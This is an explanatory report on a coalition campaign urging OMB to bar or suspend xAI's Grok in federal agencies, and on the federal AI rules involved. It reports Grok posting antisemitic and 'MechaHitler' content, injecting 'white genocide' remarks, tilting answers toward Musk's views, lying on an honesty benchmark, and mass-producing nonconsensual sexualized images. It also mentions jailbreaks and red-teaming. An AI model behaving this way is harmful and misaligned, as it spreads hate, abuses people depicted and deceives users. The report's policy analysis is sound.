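# The Public Citizen coalition's campaign to bar Grok from US federal agencies

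## How Grok entered the federal government, and who sets the rules

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and a changing set of allies wrote three times to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use artificial intelligence. They asked OMB to bar or suspend Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, across the federal government, arguing that it broke the Trump administration's own requirements for safe, truthful and "unbiased" AI. The first letter went out on 28 August 2025 and the second on 29 October, according to Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*. In July 2026, the group requested OMB records on Grok under the Freedom of Information Act (*FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI’s Use*, 2026).

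Grok is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer questions and draft documents. xAI sells several versions under that name. The company is now part of SpaceX, which Musk also runs.

### Who writes the rules and who does the buying

OMB sets AI rules for federal agencies through memoranda to their heads, and its director, Russell Vought, signed two on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. The White House (2025) presented the two as cutting needless bureaucracy while keeping protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The coalition would rest much of its case on these memoranda, although the administration had written them mainly to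 get more AI into government more quickly.

President Trump added a third document on 23 July 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It sets two standards for the LLMs that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, known together as the Unbiased AI Principles. In the White House's text of the order, Trump gave OMB 120 days, which ran out on 20 November, to issue guidance on applying them. (The coalition cited the order as number 14099 in its first letter, a slip worth knowing about for anyone who looks it up.)

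The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the rest of the government can use and runs shared technology services. It says it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services under federal contracts.

The groups wrote to Vought at OMB rather than to GSA, which strikes the deals. The first letter, Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, shows part of the reason. OMB was about to write the guidance on the July order, and the groups wanted it to bar Grok at the same time. They asked it to work with the agencies concerned and with the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, OMB's own arm for purchasing rules. They probably also had a practical reason, though they did not state it. If GSA had refused to deal with xAI, an agency could still have gone to the company directly, as the Pentagon did in July 2025. An OMB instruction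 would apply, at least in principle, to all agencies its memoranda cover, regardless of how they acquired Grok.

### Four ways for a model to reach an agency

When officials or headlines call an AI model "approved" for government use, the word can mean four different things, and Grok's status varied among them.

The most basic route into federal agencies is a listing on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, which GSA describes in *Multiple Award Schedule* as a long-term governmentwide contract that gives agencies access to commercial products at fair prices. The Schedule mainly saves agencies time. Without preset terms, they would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). Before listing a company, GSA checks its finances, capacity to deliver, past performance, record of integrity and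 business ethics, and prices. None of these checks covers how a chatbot answers questions. When GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 5 August 2025, Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its Federal Acquisition Service, said the agency was focused on truthful models free of ideological bias, but GSA's announcement described no test for this. Agencies don't have to order any product on the Schedule.

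Under OneGov, a strategy GSA launched in April 2025, GSA negotiates directly with a product's maker to get one price and one set of terms for the whole government. Agencies had usually bought software through resellers, often signing separate contracts for the same product and paying premium prices, by GSA's account. OneGov is easy to confuse with the Schedule because agencies can also get OneGov terms through resellers on the Schedule. An early deal with Google cut the price of its Workspace software by 71% for a limited period, and by August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering their models for $1 per agency for a year. People familiar with the OpenAI and Anthropic deals told FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, that the low prices seemed designed to get agencies to authorize the products sooner. xAI did not get a OneGov agreement until September 2025, four weeks after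 the first letter (GSA, 2025).

In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a free platform where federal employees could test chat, code-writing and document-summary tools before their agencies decided what to buy. It began as a six-month trial in which partner agencies signed memorandums of understanding, according to U.S. Digital Corps' *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. GSA already had an in-house chatbot, GSAi, which it had given its own staff that March and was working to extend to other agencies, as FedScoop reported in *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. For platforms of this kind, GSA did test how models behave, but one official played down what inclusion in GSAi meant, telling FedScoop that a new model was like another option on a menu, with no promise that it was a great one.

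In the last step, the agency itself decides whether to use a model and for what. M-25-21 applies here because it governs use. An agency can reach this step without using GSA's deals. The Pentagon bought from xAI under its own acquisition authority. GSA's own staff reached commercial models through cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google that the agency already paid for. Microsoft's service included Grok 3, so another agency with the same cloud contract could perhaps have used Grok without signing anything with xAI. There is also no single security review that every model must pass. FedScoop has noted that FedRAMP, the federal program that coordinates security reviews of cloud services, does not automatically apply to every piece of software or AI tool.

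### Grok in government before the first letter

Grok seems to have been used in government before xAI had a public federal contract for it. On 16 April 2025, four months before Public Citizen wrote to Vought, 48 House Democrats wrote to him about AI at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Musk then led. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Beyer (2025), cited a press report that a DOGE staffer also employed at SpaceX had built an assistant for DOGE on xAI's Grok-2 model and hosted it on a subdomain of an outside website. They asked whether the administration had used xAI's models and whether Grok had gone through any procurement process first. They were concerned more about sensitive data and Musk's conflicts of interest than about anything the chatbot wrote.

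Reuters reported on 23 May, citing three unnamed people, that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok to analyze government data (*Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns*, 2025). It also reported that DOGE staff had told Department of Homeland Security officials to use Grok although the department had not approved it. A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular tool, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary (*Reported*, 2025). It is hard to judge the extent of this use from unnamed sources and a partial denial.

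GSA's dealings with xAI are better documented. A source told FedScoop, for *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, that agency employees met xAI representatives on 4 June, without Musk. FedScoop also found an xAI service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, which resells technology to government, with a file marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". On 10 July, *Grok for gov?* reported that GSA staff were discussing Grok 3 on a public page of the code-sharing site GitHub, where one employee was struggling to get access to the model for testing. Two people said that Grok had recently been approved for GSAi. The GitHub page was no longer public after the story ran.

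That week, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologized and days later, on Monday 14 July, launched "Grok for Government", a set of products for federal, state and local agencies, according to FedScoop's *Elon Musk’s Grok is now working with the US government*. The company's announcement, which now uses the name "xAI for Government", promised custom models for national security work, engineers with security clearances and, soon, versions for classified systems (xAI, 2025). It also cited a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and a place on the GSA Schedule, which xAI said gave every federal department, agency and office access to its products.

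The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day as xAI's, each with the same ceiling (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). xAI's contract was therefore less of a special favor than some of the reaction implied. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, so it does not show how much xAI earned.

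Congressional Democrats objected. Ten Jewish House members led by Laura Friedman of California asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter whether Musk could alter the Pentagon's version of Grok on his own, and whether anyone had audited it to help prevent another antisemitic outburst, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch of the House Oversight Committee wrote to GSA, warning that agencies might be able to adopt Grok without the privacy and cybersecurity steps required by law. They also requested GSA's communications with xAI and the financial disclosures of the staff evaluating xAI's models, as FedScoop reported in *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok's use in government*.

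By early August GSA was testing Grok alongside its rivals. Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, told FedScoop in *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok* that his team was red-teaming the models, or deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The team planned to run each one without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), then with an ordinary one, then with a hostile one. Varying the system prompt was especially relevant to Grok, since a line in its own prompt had apparently set off the July posts. GSA would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a safety board. Whitman called the work "measurement" and said the agency was not putting Grok into operation, which is hard to reconcile with the July report that Grok already had approval for GSAi.

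USAi opened in mid-August without Grok. FedScoop, citing Wired, reported that xAI had been in line for a deal like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the plan collapsed after the antisemitic posts. Two of Wired's sources said they believed the posts were the cause. A GSA spokesperson did not confirm this, saying only that a model's absence from the platform was not a final decision and that GSA was applying the same due diligence to every company.

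It is unclear whether Grok was still on the Schedule by then. By mid-August, Carahsoft's website no longer showed xAI's federal offering, only one for state and local governments. Gruenbaum then emailed GSA staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (the White House). Wired obtained the emails, and Engadget summarized them in *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*. But FedScoop, covering the coalition's letter at the end of the month, described Grok for Government as on the Schedule. The listing probably lapsed for a time, and officials were restoring it in the days around the letter, but anything more specific would be guesswork. If the email is accurate, the coalition was asking one White House office to block a product that the White House wanted back on sale.

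### The organizers

Public Citizen, which led the campaign, is a progressive consumer rights group. J.B. Branch, its Big Tech accountability advocate, has been its spokesman on Grok. FedScoop's *Advocacy groups urge OMB to bar Grok from federal government* reports that Public Citizen organized the first letter with Color of Change, an online racial justice organization. Branch focused on accuracy and on xAI's failure to publish safety information. In a statement for Public Citizen's *New Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation*, Portia Allen-Kyle, Color of Change's interim executive director, placed Grok in a longer history of government technology that has harmed Black Americans, citing false accusations based on facial recognition and disproportionate tax audits.

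Thirty-two organizations signed the letter in August, few of which work mainly on AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Distributed AI Research Institute do, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center works in a related field. Other signatories included consumer groups such as the Consumer Federation of America, the good-government group Common Cause, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and the National Employment Law Project. PFLAG, which supports LGBTQ people and their families, also signed, as did several environmental organizations, including Memphis Community Against Pollution. Axios, which broke the news of the letter, pointed out that most of the signatories oppose much of what Trump does. They nevertheless based their argument on his own AI policy.

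## The coalition's case: three letters and their demands

In all three letters, the coalition argued that OMB should stop the use of Grok across the government. It said that federal rules let agencies buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and require agencies to stop using AI systems whose risks they cannot control. It also said that Grok has a public record of false, bigoted and sexually abusive output, and that no agency has published an evaluation showing that Grok meets the rules despite that record.

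The missing evaluation matters because press reports alone may not prove that Grok broke the rules. Officials could answer that the government's version differs from the one on X, or that xAI has since fixed the fault. Without a published evaluation, nobody outside government can check such an answer, so the groups can reasonably ask agencies to stop using Grok until someone has checked it. The groups also claimed that OMB's memoranda require a published finding, but neither the August nor the October letter cites a page for this.

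### What Grok posted in 2025

In August, Public Citizen (2025) and its allies listed six kinds of Grok output and cited press reports for each. The item on climate denial also cited alleged Clean Air Act violations, which concern gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site and are unrelated to the chatbot's answers.

The earliest of the main incidents began on 14 May 2025, when Grok started answering X users' questions about baseball, video games and HBO with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. The groups described these as accusations that South Africans were committing genocide, which is stronger than the replies reporters quoted. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a PolitiFact fact-check, quoted a reply in which Grok called the claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts had rejected it. xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions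 without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, Newsday (2025) reported. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same answer by asking about a photo from a dog show. The unauthorized change is more troubling than the wording of the replies because it let one person put a political message into unrelated conversations across X. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to tighten review of changes to them.

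That same week, Grok gave a user the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, then expressed skepticism about it, saying "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The reply also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide, according to The Independent. The coalition's wording, that Grok voiced skepticism and repeated denialist talking points, is fair. The State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimization of the number of victims. A later post from Grok attributed the reply to the 14 May change, though a chatbot's account of its own malfunction is weak evidence.

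The July episode was far worse, and the coalition's few words about it, if anything, understated it. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and over the holiday weekend the company added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. By 8 July Grok was posting that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in anti-white activism and that Hitler would be the best person to deal with it. It was also calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character, which a later post passed off as "pure satire", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). According to a letter to xAI released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

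xAI's postmortem blamed a different set of instructions from the one that reporters had noticed. The software developer Willison (2025) passed on an objection from a reader, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a change of prompt could push other companies' models into Nazism. If the prompt was the cause, Bicking argued, then xAI had a much looser approach to safety than its competitors.

Grok 4 had faults related to those of Grok 3, the model behind the July posts. This weakens the reply the government could make, that xAI later sold agencies Grok 4 and a faster variant, Grok 4 Fast. xAI admitted that when a user asked Grok 4 its surname, it searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported for Fortune that when asked for an opinion, the model looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject so as to agree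 with the company. xAI said it had adjusted the prompts to deal with both problems.

The coalition's letters omit Grok's searches for Musk's views and an episode from February 2025, when Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added those instructions without approval and that the company had reversed the change. Both cases support the charge of ideological bias better than much of the evidence in the letters, because they show Grok's answers being skewed toward its owner.

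In October the groups added remarks by Musk, including that Grok was "very dumb" and had been "too compliant to user prompts". The remark about compliance is an admission about the July posts, but "very dumb" is a poor choice because the article the groups cited for it, judging by the headline in their February footnote, is about Musk's anger that Grok had cited reliable sources against him.

### The safety reports

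In August the groups also wrote that no safety information about Grok was publicly available, and quoted industry experts who had called this "reckless" and "completely irresponsible". The experts were Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whose employers sell competing models to the same agencies. Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, the Futurism article that the coalition cited, that Barak acknowledged the conflict of interest and insisted that competition was not the point.

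Their complaint was sound when they made it in July. xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, the report where AI developers usually describe a model's risks and test results, even though it had committed to being open about such things at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Public Citizen therefore claimed more than anyone outside xAI knew when it summarized the August letter as citing a "lack of any safety testing".

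By then the claim about public information was probably out of date as well. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, eight days before the letter. The groups may already have finished drafting, or xAI may have posted the card later than its date suggests, but neither would explain the later letters. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed on 19 September, and the coalition's October and February letters still demanded test results without mentioning either card.

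The groups missed some useful evidence this way. To measure honesty, xAI used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. Testers record the model's answer when it has a reason to lie, ask separately what it believes, and count how often the answer contradicts a consistent belief. Grok 4's rate was 43%. For political bias, xAI asked paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and then the reverse, and had another model judge whether the two answers differed in tone. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias), Grok 4 averaged 0.36. The card gives no scores for competing models and no pass mark, so the groups couldn't have used these numbers to show that Grok is worse than the alternatives, but they are the company's own figures on the two qualities the executive order calls for. xAI's main safeguard on both was instructions in the system prompt, and xAI had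 traced the failures of May and July to prompts.

In August the groups cited security researchers who had found Grok "easy to jailbreak", meaning easy to trick into ignoring its safety rules. But xAI reported in its model card that, with new safeguards, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of a large set of harmful requests, even under jailbreak attempts.

### The sexualized images

The February letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), shifted the coalition's emphasis from politics to sexual abuse. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. The trend seems to have started with adult-content creators promoting themselves, but other users almost immediately made the same requests for photographs of women who had not consented and of children.

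The coalition wrote that on 28 December alone Grok had reportedly produced about one nonconsensual sexual deepfake per minute. The figure comes from *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025) by Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-made images. Its staff browsed Grok's public photo tab on 31 December and counted sexualized pictures of seemingly real women with no clear sign of consent, in what the company called a brief, limited review. The coalition got the date wrong and applied the rate from a short observation to a whole day.

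The letter also used the smallest figure available. On 22 January, eleven days before the letter, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published an estimate that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted and classified them with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 as sexualized, 101 of them likely showing children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled to all 4.6 million images, those 101 imply about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from a generated picture adds more uncertainty.

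Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported a lower figure for the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, or 41% of what it posted. The two estimates differ partly because CCDH included men and children and counted underwear and swimwear as sexual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used another sample and found that 53% of images showed people in minimal attire. The three studies used different methods and reached similar conclusions, so the scale of the problem is not in serious doubt.

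CCDH did not measure consent, but Public Citizen's Branch described all three million images as nonconsensual. Branch's argument that the abuse was foreseeable, made in the Lawfare essay *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (2026), is better supported. The essay cites sexual images from Grok's new image tools in August 2024, Musk's invitation in February 2025 to post "unhinged" adult content from Grok, and reports in mid-2025 of users asking Grok to remove women's clothes. The coalition's warning in August 2025 was a single line in a list, but one of its members, the Consumer Federation of America, had been more specific. On 15 August, the federation led fifteen groups in asking for an investigation of xAI's image and video tool, and it repeated the request in January in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

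By the time of the February letter, xAI had reduced the number of sexualized images Grok was producing on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by mid-January the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, but that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit material. The groups therefore had grounds to describe the harm as continuing, but they did not show that the versions offered to agencies could make such images at all. The episode does support criticism of xAI as a supplier, because it released a tool with weak safeguards after public warnings and then took more than a week to restrict it.

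### From a ban to a suspension

| Letter | What should happen to Grok | What OMB should disclose | Who should answer for the decision | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Prohibit all federal use | No demand | No demand | 32 |
| 29 October 2025 | Suspend the OneGov offer until a full compliance determination | Whether anyone has evaluated Grok against the order; all safety tests, red-teaming results and risk assessments | OMB explains to Congress and the public how the deal fits the rules | 25 |
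| 2 February 2026 | Same suspension | Same disclosures | OMB opens a formal investigation and states the legal basis for keeping Grok available | 30 |

The important change came in October, after GSA had made Grok available to every agency and the groups were no longer trying to keep it out. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) asked for a pause and a "compliance determination", the coalition's term for a formal finding on whether Grok meets the federal rules. These requests are easier to defend than a ban because OMB could grant them without conceding that Grok had broken any rule, and a refusal would raise the question of whether anyone had checked. The groups also corrected the executive order's number and added Senate testimony by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, which they read as an admission that Grok's outputs violated the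 order.

In February the coalition asked for an inquiry into both Grok and how it had got through procurement, and copied in the Federal Trade Commission. In one passage of the letter, the groups argue for removing Grok from the OneGov contract completely, but their formal demand is still a suspension.

The signatories changed more than their total number did. Eleven groups that signed in August did not sign in October, including PFLAG, Consumer Action and UltraViolet Action, and four groups joined, including Oxfam America and the United Church of Christ's media justice ministry. Five new groups signed in February, including the teachers' union AFT and the National Association of Voice Actors. MPower Change and UltraViolet returned, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Employment Law Project dropped off. The letters don't explain the departures, and groups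 often miss a sign-on deadline without having changed their minds. Nineteen organizations signed all three letters.

### Holding Trump to his own order

Using the "woke AI" order gave groups mostly at odds with Trump a clear advantage, because an administration that had promised to keep biased models out of government would have to apply that promise to Musk's chatbot or explain why it didn't apply. The groups also needed no new law from Congress, and they already supported some of the existing rules. In March 2025, EPIC had joined more than a dozen organizations in urging OMB to keep the minimum risk practices for government AI that it had inherited from the previous administration (EPIC, 2025).

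One sentence in the August letter weakened the tactic. The groups wrote that, until Congress passed robust legislation, "no LLM, including Grok, should be trusted for use by the federal government". On that view Grok's record hardly matters, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would also be barred. In a statement accompanying the letter, Color of Change went further and called the idea that AI is neutral false and dangerous. If no model can be neutral, an order demanding neutrality rules out all of them, and Grok's failure to comply does not distinguish it from the others.

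Someone can believe both that no LLM belongs in government yet and that Grok fails the lower standard the government has set for itself. But the groups presented the two positions together without distinguishing them, so a skeptical official could conclude that they would have objected to any model. They dropped the sentence from the later letters. *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (Branch, 2025), published the day after the October letter, still criticized the $1 deals with other AI companies but called Grok an "outlier" in its tendency to repeat far-right and other extremist views.

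### Branch's replies to objections

*The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch's early 2026 essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, gives the fullest version of the case and addresses three objections.

Branch answers the claim that suspension would hurt American innovation by saying that the question concerns one product with a bad record, and that oversight is not a retreat from AI. This is mostly convincing, because agencies could already get OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for a token price, so a pause on Grok would have done them little harm. However, Branch had complained in October that federal deals were concentrating business in a few large firms, and removing one supplier does nothing for competition. The innovation objection also still applies fully to the August position that no LLM should be in government, since Branch's reply defends only the suspension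 of one product.

The second objection is that suspending Grok would censor a platform aligned with conservatives. Branch replies that buying decisions assess risk and reliability and do not express a viewpoint, and that everyone should want to protect children from sexual exploitation. This is convincing on the images. A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general pressed xAI to do more, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz said many of the posts appeared to be clear violations of the law, as quoted in eWeek's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk Over Grok’s Sexualized AI Deepfakes*. Branch's evidence of consensus, a near-unanimous House vote to release the Epstein files, has nothing to do with procurement. The reply is much weaker on political bias, because the order the coalition relied on makes ideological slant a ground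 for rejecting a model, and applying it requires some judgment about viewpoints.

One objection is that every LLM has flaws, so it is unfair to single out Grok. Branch answers that governance "is not comparative in that sense" and that failures elsewhere don't excuse Grok's. That is true of a fixed minimum standard, but an agency would then have to apply the same standard to every model, and Branch doesn't say what that standard is or whether Grok's competitors meet it. Agencies also have to compare products when choosing between them.

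Comparing Grok with its competitors would have strengthened Branch's case. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, found it less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. This finding is more persuasive than criticism from OpenAI or Anthropic staff because Microsoft earns money when customers use Grok. More recently, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index grades companies' safety practices, not the accuracy of their chatbots, and even the leader, Anthropic, got a C+. The objectors are therefore right that the whole field has problems, but the available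 comparisons put xAI near the bottom.

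## Whether the federal rules require a ban

A poor safety record does not by itself bar a company from selling to the government, so the coalition's legal claim depends on the wording of the federal rules. None of them requires a government-wide ban on Grok. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop certain uses of AI, M-25-22 took effect days too late to cover the OneGov deal, and Executive Order 14319 is partly about what a developer intended and disclosed. The coalition's best argument comes from OMB's December 2025 guidance, which the groups did not name in their February letter.

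### The duty to stop using an AI system

In August, Public Citizen (2025) and its allies cited page 3 of M-25-21 for the claim that agencies must discontinue an AI system if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. The page does contain that instruction, but in a paragraph about what the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls high-impact AI, right after a sentence about high-impact AI that performs badly. The instruction therefore seems to apply only to high-impact AI, and the memorandum's appendix, which the groups quoted OMB as making mandatory, removes most of the remaining doubt. In the appendix, OMB limits the risk requirements to high-impact uses and tells agencies to discontinue the AI function when a particular high-impact use doesn't comply.

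Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's civil rights, their access to benefits or credit, or their health and safety. The label applies to a use of AI, not to a product, so an agency that had to stop using Grok to screen loan applications could keep using it to summarize meetings. M-25-21 could require the blanket suspension the groups wanted only if every federal use of Grok were high-impact.

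Agencies make these decisions themselves. Each agency's chief AI officer tracks its high-impact uses and can waive a safeguard if a written risk assessment shows that applying it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The officer can also exempt pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum safeguards by certifying them. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they had the safeguards in place. In February, two months before that deadline, the groups called Grok's continued availability a direct violation of OMB's risk requirements.

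The groups could have cited a broader sentence in OMB's appendix, which covers more than high-impact uses and requires agencies to ensure that their AI use is "trustworthy, secure, and accountable". But the sentence sets no test for compliance and no consequence for failing to comply, so it would have supported a political complaint better than a legal one.

### The missing determination

Public Citizen and its allies misread M-25-21 when they wrote in October that it required GSA at least to publish a determination of its assessment of Grok. OMB lists kinds of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact. If an official concludes that a listed use is not high-impact, the official must put that in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Agencies must publish their waivers in the same way, and the deadline for both was 3 April 2026. The memorandum does not require an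 agency that negotiates a price on behalf of others to publish a finding about the product. GSA might have had to publish something about its own use of Grok, but that would have concerned the task Grok was used for and might have revealed little about the chatbot's accuracy or politics.

M-25-22 bars contract terms that would stop agencies from sharing a vendor's test results internally, but it does not require agencies to publish them.

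Agencies other than the Pentagon and the intelligence services must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The coalition would have had firmer legal support for demanding those inventories than for demanding a ban, and the inventories might have shown where Grok was in use. Hickok (2026) reported in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the government had published no use cases by a November 2025 deadline. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed all three of the coalition's letters.

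### Five days too early for M-25-22

M-25-22 looks like a better fit because it governs purchasing, but the Office of Management and Budget applied it only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to options that extend older contracts after that date. GSA announced its OneGov deal with xAI five days earlier, on 25 September. The timing may well be a coincidence, since GSA had been making similar deals since August. The Pentagon's July award also came too early, and M-25-22 does not apply to AI bought as part of a national security system in any case.

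Where the memorandum does apply, agencies must test a product "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing it, and their contracts must let them keep testing it afterwards. They should use data that the vendor cannot see. If they leave the testing to the vendor, they must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. This is close to the evaluation the coalition wanted, but agencies don't have to publish the results.

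The groups also overstated what M-25-22 requires. In August they quoted a line about ensuring that an agency's use of the AI it buys will conform to M-25-21, but it comes from an instruction to revise purchasing procedures within 270 days, or by 29 December 2025. In February, Public Citizen and its allies wrote that both memoranda require agencies to discontinue AI whose risks they cannot mitigate. M-25-22 only advises agencies to set criteria for retiring an AI system, where practicable.

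### Outputs, intentions and disclosure

Executive Order 14319 deals with bias directly. In it the White House tells agency heads to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two principles:

- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
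- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Truth-seeking is mainly a standard for outputs, while neutrality also depends on the developer's intent and openness. Trump ordered OMB to let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, so a company that openly gave its model a political slant could come closer to complying than one that hid the same slant. He also ordered OMB to allow for technical limitations, so a few false answers would not disqualify a model. This allowance is sensible because agencies could not otherwise buy any LLM.

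Under this standard, Grok's "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025 are strong evidence of a failure of truth-seeking but weaker evidence on neutrality, because xAI can reply that it never intended them. The February 2025 instructions to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump are the closest to a partisan judgment deliberately built into Grok, although xAI blamed an employee. The sexualized images, which dominated the third letter, have little to do with either principle.

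Timing was again a problem for the coalition, because the order requires compliance terms in contracts signed after OMB issues its guidance, and OMB had issued none when GSA made its deal with xAI. Agencies must also add the terms to older LLM contracts, but only as far as is practicable and the contracts allow. The order directs OMB to make exceptions, as appropriate, for national security systems. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Public Citizen could not sue on the order alone.

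### What OMB added in December 2025

OMB issued its guidance on 11 December, three weeks late, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum applies to any LLM an agency buys, however the agency uses it, so it does not have the limit that weakens the coalition's reading of M-25-21.

Agencies must get enough information from the vendor to determine whether the model complies with the two principles. At a minimum, they must request an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Depending on the planned use, they may also ask for system prompts, details of training and content filters, red-teaming practices, and the results of bias tests. Vought acknowledged that an agency buying through a reseller may get less information,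 because getting it depends on the developer's cooperation. This could matter for Grok, which agencies can also access through resellers and Microsoft's cloud.

Agencies must include contract terms on compliance in any solicitation or order for an LLM issued after 11 December 2025. They should label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor would then pay for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a process for reporting bad outputs.

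For existing contracts, OMB kept the order's less strict rule. Agencies should add the new terms "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend. GSA's agreement with xAI runs to March 2027, so it could continue unchanged until then. Hickok called this a massive loophole, since most of the leading developers already had federal contracts. But Vought wrote "solicitation or order", so an agency that first ordered Grok under the OneGov deal in, say, January 2026 probably had to include the new terms, even though the deal was older. The coalition could have made this argument in February, seven weeks after the guidance came out, but it relied on the April memoranda, which OMB had written more than three months before Trump signed the order.

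National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The exemption covers only those systems, not the whole Pentagon, because the memorandum applies to military departments. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

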